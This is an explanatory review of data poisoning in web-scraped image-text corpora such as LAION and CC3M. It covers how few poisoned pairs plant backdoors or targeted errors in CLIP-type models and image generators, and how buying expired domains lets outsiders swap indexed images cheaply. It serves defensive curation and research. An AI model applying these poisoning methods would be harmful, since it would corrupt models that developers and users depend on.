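# Data poisoning in image-text training corpora: measuring exposure and what dataset curation does to it

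## How image-text corpora are built and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of training examples to make a machine-learning model behave as an attacker wants. It is a particular worry for models that link images and text. The best known of these is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP gives an image and a text similar vectors if they match and dissimilar vectors if they do not. Developers use it to classify photographs, search for images and guide image generators. It learns from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image from the web and the caption or alt-text that accompanied it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million such pairs. Later public collections contain billions, far more than people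 could check by hand.

Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can in principle contribute to such a corpus. How much this matters depends on what happens to an image-text pair between publication and training.

### One pair from web page to training run

*Dataset Card for COYO-700M*, which describes a public corpus from the Korean company Kakao Brain, includes the full record of one image-text pair. The image comes from a dog blog and is 1,000 pixels wide and 988 high. Its text reads "A Pomsky dog sitting and smiling in field of orange flowers".

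The pair starts in the blog's HTML. An image tag holds the picture's address, and its alt-text attribute holds words that replace the picture when it cannot appear. Screen readers read the alt-text to blind visitors. Search engines also use it, so many site owners write it to improve their search ranking. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) report in *Who's in and who's out?* that 22.1% of the images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have no alt-text, and that 10.9% of the images with alt-text have useless text, such as the word "blank". At this stage the page's owner controls both the image and the caption, but afterwards only the curating team can rewrite the caption.

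Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saves the code of web pages in roughly monthly snapshots. The curators of a corpus search these snapshots for image tags with alt-text and then download the images from their original addresses. The caption therefore dates from the crawl, but the image is downloaded later and may have changed or vanished in between. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for comparing training sets, from snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022. They extracted about 88 billion distinct combinations of image address and text, tried to download about 40 billion of the images, and ended up with 16.8 billion image-text pairs.

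Curators then clean the pairs. To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Safety filters vary more. Gadre and colleagues ran classifiers for obscene or threatening text and for sexual images, which removed around 19% of their pairs and left 13.6 billion. They then removed near-copies of the images in their test sets, which left 13.1 billion, drew 12.8 billion pairs at random, and blurred the faces, so curators also alter some images. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal material but mostly left offensive images in the corpus, tagged so that each user could decide whether to use them.

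The CLIP-score filter made the largest cut in LAION-5B. An existing CLIP model scored how well each image matched its caption, and the curators discarded pairs that scored below 0.28 for English text or 0.26 for all other text. This removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs. The dog picture, with a score of 0.43, would pass.

The curators then publish an index that lists the images but doesn't contain them. Each entry in the LAION-5B index consists of an identifier, the image's address, the text, the image's height and width, the CLIP score, and two further scores for sexual content and watermarks. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute the omission of images to storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user has to download the images, perhaps years later. The caption in the index stays fixed, but the image is whatever the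 server at that address delivers on the day. If the blog's domain has lapsed and somebody else has bought it, the new owner chooses the image, unless the index also includes a fingerprint of the original file and the user checks the download against it.

The safety tags and CLIP score in the index describe the image that the curators downloaded. If the image has changed since then, the tags and score don't match the one in the user's copy, and the user has to recompute them for the filter to work.

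### The corpora

Six public corpora recur in the research on this subject.

| Corpus | Published | Image-text pairs | CLIP-score cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (Conceptual Captions) | 2018 | 3.3 million | none |
| CC12M (Conceptual 12M) | 2021 | 12.4 million | none |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million | 0.30 |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | 0.28 (English), 0.26 (other) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | none; scores listed |
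| CommonPool (DataComp) | 2023 | 12.8 billion | none; scores listed |

The two oldest corpora, CC3M and CC12M, appeared before CLIP filtering became common. Sharma et al. (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, extracted CC3M from billions of web pages. For both corpora, Google's image-recognition service tagged each image, and a pair was kept if enough of the tags overlapped with its text (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021, *Conceptual 12M*). CC3M's captions were also rewritten, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". In CC12M, only people's names were replaced with a placeholder, which changed about a quarter of the texts.

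*LAION-400M* (2021) introduced the first open corpus large enough to train a CLIP-type model from scratch. CommonPool has no CLIP cut-off because it is the raw material for a competition in which participants devise their own filters. The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tried produces DataComp-1B, a subset of 1.4 billion pairs.

### How CLIP learns, and what the CLIP score measures

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the version called ViT-B/32). The measure of agreement between an image vector *v* and a caption vector *c* is their cosine similarity,

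cos(*v*, *c*) = *v*·*c* / (|*v*| |*c*|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. A batch allows *N* × *N* combinations of image and caption, of which *N* are real and *N*² − *N* are wrong, and each training step pushes the cosines of the real combinations up and those of the wrong ones down. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step set 32,768 real combinations against about 1.07 billion wrong ones.

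Take a batch of only three pairs: a dog, a sailing boat and a teapot, each with its own caption. Suppose that every image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other two. The procedure multiplies the cosines by a factor, say 10 (CLIP adjusts this factor as it trains, up to a limit of 100), and converts the results into probabilities. For the dog picture the three values are 3, 1 and 1, and the probability of its own caption is

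e³ / (e³ + e + e) ≈ 0.79.

The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of this probability, which makes the loss about 0.24. The same calculation runs from captions to images, and training uses the average of the two losses.

Now suppose somebody plants a pair that gives the dog picture the caption "a teapot", in a batch that also contains the boat and a different dog with a true caption. The picture's cosines are still 0.30 with the dog caption and 0.10 with the teapot caption, but training now treats the teapot caption as correct. Its probability is only about 0.11, so the loss is 2.24, more than nine times as large as before. The training step therefore pulls the picture and the words "a teapot" strongly together. The loss calculation cannot distinguish a false pair from a true but surprising one.

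Even so, a planted pair may not have the effect the attacker wants. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that training can reduce the loss by moving the image vector, the caption vector, or both. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify the image benefits only if the image vector moves. Carlini and Terzis measure misclassification by using the model as a classifier. The user supplies texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model assigns the image to the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

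The CLIP score of a pair is this same cosine, computed with an already trained CLIP model. It can range from −1 to 1, but in *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally found values between roughly 0 and 0.4, which makes 0.28 a fairly demanding cut-off. Their metric, confusingly called CLIPScore, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, so 0.28 becomes 0.70.

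Scores from different CLIP models are not interchangeable either. The dog picture scores 0.43 under ViT-B/32 and 0.35 under the larger ViT-L/14. Hong and colleagues report that keeping the best-scoring 30% of CommonPool requires a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A cut-off is therefore close to meaningless unless the model is named. It is also hard to know how far to trust the scores, because OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs behind its CLIP models and outsiders cannot inspect them for poison.

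### Kinds of poisoning

Carlini and Terzis, who say they were the first to study such attacks on CLIP-type models, distinguish two aims. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular image. If someone had planted pairs to make the model label the Pomsky photograph a "teapot", it would still recognize other dogs. A backdoor is a learned rule that applies to any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored model might label a dog, a boat or a street scene a teapot whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner, and label the same images correctly without it.

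In clean-label poisoning, the caption of each planted pair correctly describes its image, whatever the attacker's aim. For example, if correctly captioned photographs of real teapots all contain the same faint pattern, the model may come to treat the pattern itself as a sign of a teapot. A person who checked these captions would find no error, and the pairs are unlikely to stand out by a low CLIP score, because the images and captions match. Carlini and Terzis report that earlier clean-label backdoors against ordinary image classifiers required poisoning about 1% of the training data on average, far more than their own attacks on CLIP-type models with mismatched captions.

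Those attacks assume the attacker controls both the image and the caption, as someone who owns a page before the crawl does. Someone who takes over an address in a published index can replace only the image and must work with the existing caption. Success rates measured in one situation may not hold in the other.

### Poison, noise and harmful content

Most bad pairs in a web corpus are not the result of an attack. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists mismatched texts, boilerplate alt-text, spam and duplicates as the usual defects of raw web pairs. Changpinyo and colleagues asked two annotators to rate 100 pairs from CC12M and found that 76.6% of the captions fitted their images well, compared with 90.3% reported for CC3M. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a quarter of the pairs in CC12M are poorly matched without any attack.

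Carlini and colleagues note that large models withstand plenty of random noise, but a minuscule amount of adversarial noise is enough to produce targeted mistakes. This is plausibly because the errors in careless captions vary and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker's pairs all push the model toward the same mistake. The rate of bad captions in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the danger from poison. Carlini and Terzis stress that curators wrote the usual cleaning steps to remove obvious label noise and never intended them as a security mechanism.

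Offensive and illegal content is a separate problem. It can hurt people and bring legal trouble even if it doesn't affect how the model classifies images. LAION-5B is the most serious case. Its makers' detector flagged 3% of the images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Hong and colleagues recount that a researcher later identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in the corpus, which then went offline in December 2023. LAION, the non-profit behind it, released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Safety filters are meant to catch such material, but they are imperfect, and Hong and colleagues found sexually explicit images in CommonPool after filtering. These filters are not designed to remove a picture of a dog captioned "a teapot", because neither the image nor the caption is offensive.

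### Three senses of exposure

The statement that a corpus is "exposed to poisoning" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own kind of measurement.

The attackable share is the fraction of pairs whose images an outsider could replace, whether or not anyone has done so. Researchers can measure it by checking who controls the addresses in the index, without needing the images or a trained model. Carlini and colleagues did this for ten datasets and found attackable images in every one. They wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

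The poisoned share is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of all pairs. In an experiment, the researchers know it exactly because they planted the poisoned pairs. In a real corpus, they have to estimate it by searching the downloaded images and captions with methods that miss some poison and raise false alarms. The poisoned share can exceed the attackable share, because a pair that an attacker published on his own website before the crawl is poisoned even though no outsider can replace its image. It can also be lower. A corpus of 10 million pairs might contain no poison even if 20,000 of them are at addresses that a stranger could take over, which is an attackable share of 0.2%.

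The third quantity is the effect on the trained model, which only training and testing can establish. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about it, since none of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned was significantly less accurate than a clean one. The relevant measure is the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wanted. To estimate it, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each setting of their backdoor experiments. Testing three poisoned shares this way took about 10,000 GPU hours on CC3M, which has 3 million pairs. A single training run at DataComp's largest scale takes around 40,000 GPU hours, so 32 runs would take about 1.3 million. This largely explains why the evidence on effects comes mostly from small corpora, while the surveys of attackable addresses also cover large ones.

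## How few poisoned pairs are enough to matter

A few hundred poisoned pairs can plant a backdoor in a CLIP-type model trained on three million pairs, and as few as three have made such a model misclassify one chosen image. Any method for finding poison in a corpus has to detect numbers this small. These figures come from a few experiments, mostly on small corpora, and it is not obvious how they apply to corpora of billions of pairs.

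### The first measurements

Carlini and Terzis poisoned CC3M and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as CLIP's image encoder and trained each model for 30 passes over its corpus.

"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tested targeted poisoning with a randomly chosen image and a wrong label drawn at random from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The researchers planted between 1 and 512 pairs that joined the image to captions mentioning the wrong label, trained 32 models, and counted how often the models assigned that label to the image. Three pairs in CC3M, a poisoned share of 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time, while a random guess would pick that label once in a thousand tries. Earlier attacks on semi-supervised classifiers, which learn from a mixture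 of labelled and unlabelled images, needed a poisoned share of about 0.1%.

Backdoors require more poisoned pairs than targeted poisoning does. The experiments used between 150 and 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M, and the trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the image. At 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. The higher requirement makes sense because the model has to respond to the patch on images it has never seen, whereas in targeted poisoning it only has to memorize one image.

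The damage also depends on how people use the model. Some developers train a small classifier on the image vectors instead of comparing images with texts. Carlini and Terzis found that targeted poisoning affected such classifiers whenever it affected the original model. Backdoors sometimes worked on the original model but failed on the classifier, so testing one use doesn't replace testing the other.

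### A simulation with 400 million pairs

CC3M is tiny by current standards, and the attackers in those experiments could pair any image with any caption. Carlini and colleagues used the much larger LAION-400M and replaced images but not captions, as the buyer of an expired domain could. They made these replacements only in their own copy of the corpus.

They tried two attacks. The first was meant to make CLIP misclassify a particular image, for example as an apple. For each of ten labels, they took 1,000 pairs whose captions contained the label and replaced the image in every pair with the same unrelated one. The second was meant to make a harmless image look unsafe to the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares an image's CLIP vector with those of a list of forbidden concepts. They put each of ten harmless images into 1,000 pairs that the index tagged as unsafe.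 The first attack worked for 60% of the images and the second for 90% (the paper's main text gives "above 90%").

The thousand images used in one attack are 0.00025% of the corpus. The researchers put all twenty attacks into the same training run to save money, so the model learned from about 20,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.005%. They trained only one model, and six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the 60% is a rough figure. The result is still strong evidence that poisoning works on a corpus of this size, even when the attacker can't change the captions.

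The researchers did not try fewer than 1,000 poisoned pairs in LAION-400M, so their simulation does not show that targeted poisoning needs that many there, compared with three in CC3M. They also did not plant a backdoor.

### How the trigger and the image encoder change the number

The 0.01% figure for a backdoor was measured with one trigger and one encoder. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted many kinds of poison in CC3M to create poisoned models for testing detectors. They trained models with ResNet-50 and with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. The attacks aimed to make the models label images as "banana".

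| Attack | Poisoned share | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT-B/16) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Patch, captions correct | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Picture blended into the image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
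| Trigger made by an image generator | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Many addresses in CC3M no longer work, and Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs. A share of 0.01% is therefore about 230 pairs, and 0.1% is about 2,300. They searched coarsely for the smallest share that gave a high success rate, so a smaller share between two steps might also have worked. With ViT-B/16, several triggers did poorly even at 0.1%.

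The patch attack by Huang and colleagues on ResNet-50 succeeded every time, while Carlini and Terzis had succeeded about half the time with the same share of poisoned pairs. The captions probably explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues modelled their captions on the texts of the classification test, such as "a photo of a banana", while the earlier backdoor experiments used only captions that already occurred in the corpus.

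These models are weak, correctly labeling only 15% to 17% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when given just the class names (6.4% for ViT-B/16 with the generated trigger). A trigger has little to override in a model that mislabels five photographs in six. A better model might keep responding to the picture's content despite the trigger, but it might also learn the trigger faster. Carlini and Terzis found that models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million learned it in some runs, and those with 30 million learned it every time.

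The gap between the two encoders is just as hard to interpret. Vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, so the low figures for ViT-B/16 may be due more to training on only 2.3 million pairs than to any resistance to poison. Attacks mostly succeeded against a closely related transformer in the LAION-400M simulation, though these were targeted attacks, which also worked on ViT-B/16 in CC3M. This table is not a good reason to choose a transformer as a defence.

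### Image generators

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, learn from the same kind of corpus. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked these models without a trigger, aiming to corrupt an everyday word so that a prompt containing "dog" would produce a cat.

The Nightshade paper first tests plain mislabelling, such as putting pictures of cats under captions about dogs. The attacks targeted 121 objects and art styles in a model trained from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, where each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs. Human judges rated 82% of the resulting pictures as wrong with 500 poisoned pairs, and 98% with 1,000. The improved method, Nightshade, alters real photographs so that, for example, a dog still looks like a dog to people but resembles a cat to the model. About 100 such images were enough to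 corrupt a concept, and 50 gave a success rate of 70–80%.

They also poisoned Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which were current in 2023, while training them further on 100,000 new pairs. About 100 poisoned images were again enough, although these models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept. Those earlier samples were no longer part of the training, so the result doesn't show that one poisoned image can overcome nearly 10,000 clean ones. The poisoned images made up about 0.1% of the new pairs, ten times their share in the model trained from scratch.

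After 250 concepts were poisoned with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL became much worse at drawing anything, including things that nobody had attacked. This took 25,000 poisoned images, or one for every four clean pairs in that round of training. That is a much larger share than the small ones that matter elsewhere.

Nightshade is also a public tool, which the team offers to artists to deter companies from using their work without permission. The team reports 250,000 downloads in the first five days. That figure doesn't measure how many altered images ended up on the web, but a curator can no longer assume that only a few researchers know how to make them.

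### Count or share

Suppose 300 poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 3 million pairs. An attacker targeting LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs, would need 585,000 poisoned pairs if success depends on their share of the corpus, but still only 300 if it depends on their number.

Carlini and Terzis tested how a backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the corpus. Training 32 models for every setting would have taken too much compute, so they trained 8 and used a different measure. They added the trigger to two different images and computed the cosine similarity of the model's vectors for them. Ordinary images had a similarity of around 0.1. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, images with the trigger reached 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. They then shrank the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed.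 With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong at 50,000 pairs and at 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it was as strong as with 300 in corpora of up to a million pairs, but weaker at two and three million.

In this range, the number of poisoned pairs matters far more than their share of the dataset, but clean data can still weaken an attack that uses close to the minimum number. The range ends at datasets of 3 million pairs, about 1/2,000 the size of LAION-5B.

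More recent image-text work found effects at the same order of magnitude. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a million pairs from CC3M and tried to make poisoned captions more effective. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 23 of 24 images with 35 poisoned pairs per image, or 0.0035% of the corpus, and adding more barely helped. They also put backdoors in the text, so that a certain phrase in a search query brings up pictures of boats. With 50 to 75 poisoned pairs, these backdoors put the intended images among the top five results more than 80% of the time. However, the corpus stayed at a million pairs in the runs that varied the amount of poison, so these results can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the corpus.

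The best evidence on this question comes from models that process only text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models also received more text, as is usual. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 with no loss of effect. The result was much the same when Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This suggests that the backdoor did not survive dilution merely because larger models learn more from each example.

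A likely reason is that adding clean data doesn't reduce the number of times the model trains on poisoned pairs over the same number of passes. In a CC3M run with batches of 1,024 pairs, 300 poisoned pairs appear in about one batch in ten, and over 30 passes the model trains on them 9,000 times. With ten times as much clean data, those 9,000 exposures would be further apart, but their number wouldn't change. Dilution then works only if training on the clean pairs in between undoes the effect of the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened their backdoors slowly, and Shan and colleagues still measured 84% success after 200,000 additional clean pairs. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *BadCLIP++* that ordinary backdoors planted at low shares do fade in later fine-tuning, because the clean data dominates. Their own attack is designed to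 last, but they tested it at a share of 0.3%, in part with control over the training itself, so their results are weak evidence about the minimum.

Two results from targeted poisoning suggest that the number of poisoned pairs needed is not constant across corpora. Three pairs in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 pairs among the 15 million in YFCC succeeded about 20% of the time. The poisoned share was the same, but YFCC had five times as many poisoned pairs, so a rule based on count alone would predict more success there. With 32 models, the difference could be partly chance, and the two corpora differ in other ways.

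Shan and colleagues added clean pairs about the concept under attack and found that the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the clean pairs, at about 2% of their number. If this held in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B, an attack on "dragon", which about 0.104% of the pairs (624,000) relate to, would need about 12,500 poisoned pairs. An attack on "portrait", which 3.28% relate to, would need nearly 400,000.

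These findings fit together if what matters is how much clean data contradicts the poison. Roughly,

*n* ≈ *n*₀ + *rK*,

where *n* is the number of poisoned pairs needed, *n*₀ is a fixed minimum, *K* is the number of clean pairs that teach the model the opposite, and *r* is the number of poisoned pairs needed to outweigh each of them. Hardly any clean image contains the attacker's checkerboard, so *K* is close to zero for a backdoor and the size of the corpus drops out. For "dog", *K* includes every honest picture of a dog, and *r* is about 0.02 for Nightshade. The formula is a way to organize the results and has not been fitted to them. For image-text backdoors in corpora of billions, a constant count is the best guess available, but it rests on small image-text experiments and an analogy with text.

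### What this asks of curation

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, collecting more clean data is no defence. A filter that removes half of the clean pairs and half of the poisoned ones would help, because it would cut 300 poisoned pairs to 150, but a curator who measures only the poisoned share would see no change. If success depends on the share instead, as it seems to within a concept for image generators, the same filter doesn't help.

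To prevent a backdoor, curation has to leave fewer poisoned pairs than the attack needs. The required poison recall, the share of poisoned pairs a detector catches, depends on how many the attacker planted. Reducing 1,000 poisoned pairs to 100 requires 90% recall. If the attacker controls 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 pairs, reducing them to 100 requires 99.75%. Even 100 may still be too many, since 75 were enough in corpora of up to a million pairs.

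Random sampling is a poor way to find so few poisoned pairs. In CC3M, 300 poisoned pairs are one in 11,000, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires checking about 33,000 random pairs. In LAION-5B, the same 300 would be one in 19.5 million, and the sample would have to contain about 58 million pairs.

A defense against targeted poisoning has to remove nearly every poisoned pair. If an attacker plants 35 pairs and a detector finds 90% of them, three or four remain, and in CC3M that many were enough for the attack to succeed about 40% of the time. The planted pairs all show the same image, however, so a curator who finds one can search for the rest, unless the attacker has altered the copies too much.

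## Measuring how much of a corpus outsiders could replace

In August 2022, an outsider with $1,000 could have gained control of about 2,600 images in CC3M, 200,000 in LAION-400M or 750,000 in COYO-700M by buying expired web domains. These figures come from a survey by Carlini and colleagues, which remains the main measurement of how much of a corpus outsiders could replace.

### One address, two images

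Because an index lists addresses instead of images, the curators and a later user can receive different pictures from the same address. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to change the index or know who will download the corpus and when, because whoever controls the domain answers every later request.

A user who suspects that an image in one of LAION's corpora has been replaced can't get the original from LAION. According to its *Questions, answered*, LAION downloaded the images, computed their CLIP vectors and then discarded the images.

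Domain names change hands because they are held on short leases in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into server addresses. If an owner stops paying the renewal fee, anyone can register the name, and old links across the web will still point to it. Criminals already exploit this in other settings. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on the outside scripts that websites load, cites a 2022 case in which somebody re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. Over 40 online shops were still loading its script, and the new owner used it to steal credit card numbers.

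### How the survey worked

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in each index from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist. This rule excludes domains whose servers were only down for a day. It also misses lapsed domains that someone else had already registered, since those have DNS records again. The researchers checked separately for hostile takeovers of this kind and found none.

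LAION-400M's images are spread over 5.6 million domains. At the researchers' self-imposed limit of 500 requests a second, looking up every domain once would take only about three hours.

Not every expired domain is for sale, so Carlini and colleagues called a domain buyable only if it had expired and at least one registrar offered it in August 2022. They left out domains held by squatters, who register lapsed domains to resell them, because buying from them is often slow and expensive.

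Finally, they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added domains in that order until their total price reached $1,000. A domain with 900 images at $12 offers 75 images per dollar, so it ranks above one with 3,000 images at $200, which offers 15. They requested prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, which may be one reason they give the buyable shares as lower bounds.

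Carlini and colleagues counted only images on expired domains. Attackers can also replace images by breaking into a website, pressuring its owner or intercepting an unencrypted download, so the share of the corpus they could replace is larger than the share on expired domains.

### The results by corpus

The three parts of LAION-5B are listed separately below: pairs with English captions, pairs in other languages, and pairs whose language the curators couldn't determine. PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face are older collections of celebrity photographs labelled with names.

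| Corpus | Published | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Buyable images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12.4 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 15,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
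| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |

The percentages come from the table in the paper. The paper's text gives a somewhat different range for the buyable share, 0.02% to 0.79%. The figures in the last column are rounded percentages multiplied by the size of the corpus, so they show only the order of magnitude.

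Carlini and colleagues compare these shares with 0.01%, the poisoned share at which earlier backdoors worked on CC3M, and conclude that every dataset is exposed. The evidence on backdoors suggests, however, that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs rather than a fixed share. If so, a low percentage in a very large corpus is not reassuring. LAION-2B-en has the lowest buyable share in the table, but the same budget buys almost 90 times as many images there as in CC3M.

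At the prices Google's registrar listed in July 2023, controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, or roughly 700 per dollar, compared with about 200 per dollar when spending the full $1,000. A few cheap domains with many images therefore account for much of the exposure.

The buyer cannot change the captions, which limits the possible attacks. When the researchers simulated attacks on LAION-400M, they chose ten ImageNet classes as target labels, each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on cheap, buyable domains. Rarer words appear in fewer captions. If 0.1% of the 200,000 buyable pairs mention dragons, the buyer has about 200 captions for an attack on "dragon", which may not be enough. A curator worried about particular concepts would do better to count the attackable pairs for each concept than to rely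 on a single figure for the whole corpus.

### Age and exposure on the first day

Carlini and colleagues report that the older a dataset is, the easier it is to poison. The three face datasets, which were seven to twelve years old at the time of the survey, had 3.7% to 6.5% of their images on expired domains, while no image-text corpus exceeded about 1.5%. Three collections of web documents with images, released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had 0.09% to 0.24%.

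Among the seven image-text corpora, however, the age effect is weak. COYO-700M was the newest and had the highest share, and CC12M had slightly more than CC3M, which is three years older. The evidence for an age effect therefore comes mainly from the face datasets, whose images come from different kinds of websites. COYO's result may also be partly due to how it was measured. Its index appeared on 30 August 2022, too late for a full set of lookups in May, and using fewer lookups causes more temporary faults to be counted as expired domains.

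The researchers surveyed COYO on the day it was released to check whether a brand-new index is safe. They found that $1,000 would already buy the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Kakao Brain had taken nearly a year to collect the corpus, so some of the domains it indexed first had expired before anyone outside the company could download the images. Downloading a corpus promptly after release therefore reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it.

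### Dead links and lapsed domains

Old indexes contain many dead links, though their number is not necessarily a good measure of exposure. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) reports that over 20% of the content was gone from 24 datasets with a combined 270 million addresses. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a loss of about 10% for LAION-5B in its experiments.

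Most dead links are no use to an attacker, because the site's owner has deleted or moved the picture but still holds the domain. In the survey, about 0.4% of the images across the three parts of LAION-5B were on expired domains. Compared with the 10% of links that were dead, this suggests that roughly one dead link in 25 pointed to a domain that somebody else could register. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different samples and dates.

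A curator can easily deal with dead links on expired domains by deleting them from the index. A domain without a DNS record delivers no images, so users lose nothing that day. Removing 0.71% of LAION-400M's entries in August 2022 would have eliminated all the exposure that the survey found in that dataset. The curator would have to repeat the DNS lookups, because more domains expire every month, and users would have to switch to the newest version of the index.

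### What has changed since the survey

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey since 2023. The shares in the table are therefore about four years old for most corpora. The shares have probably risen since then, because the old indexes still list the same addresses and owners keep abandoning domains. A repeat survey could still show a fall, because a lapsed domain drops out of the count as soon as somebody buys it, whatever the buyer intends.

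Newer evidence covers only the loss of images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a recent crawl that processed about 372 million URLs from DataComp. Of these, 76.1% returned a file and 39.6% yielded a usable image. Most of the drop between those two figures came from a rule that rejected images with a short side under 256 pixels. The crawl statistics don't separate lapsed domains from deleted images.

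Re-LAION-5B has 5.5 billion pairs. All its links were already in LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), which drew on web crawls up to September 2022. LAION removed unsafe links but did not renew the addresses. Users must now state their affiliation to obtain the index, which gives LAION some idea of who uses it but does not stop a stranger from buying a domain, especially since older copies of the index have circulated since 2022. The recent releases on LAION's *News & releases* page include an audio corpus and a video corpus, but neither replaces Re-LAION-5B.

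### Who still downloads the images

Buying a lapsed domain affects only people who download the corpus afterwards, so the attackable share would be harmless if everyone already had a copy. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. Their server logged all requests and returned an error message instead of an image.

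The server received about 15 million requests a month, some from web crawlers and other internet users who were not downloading any of the corpora. The researchers therefore counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images at the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, these criteria reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

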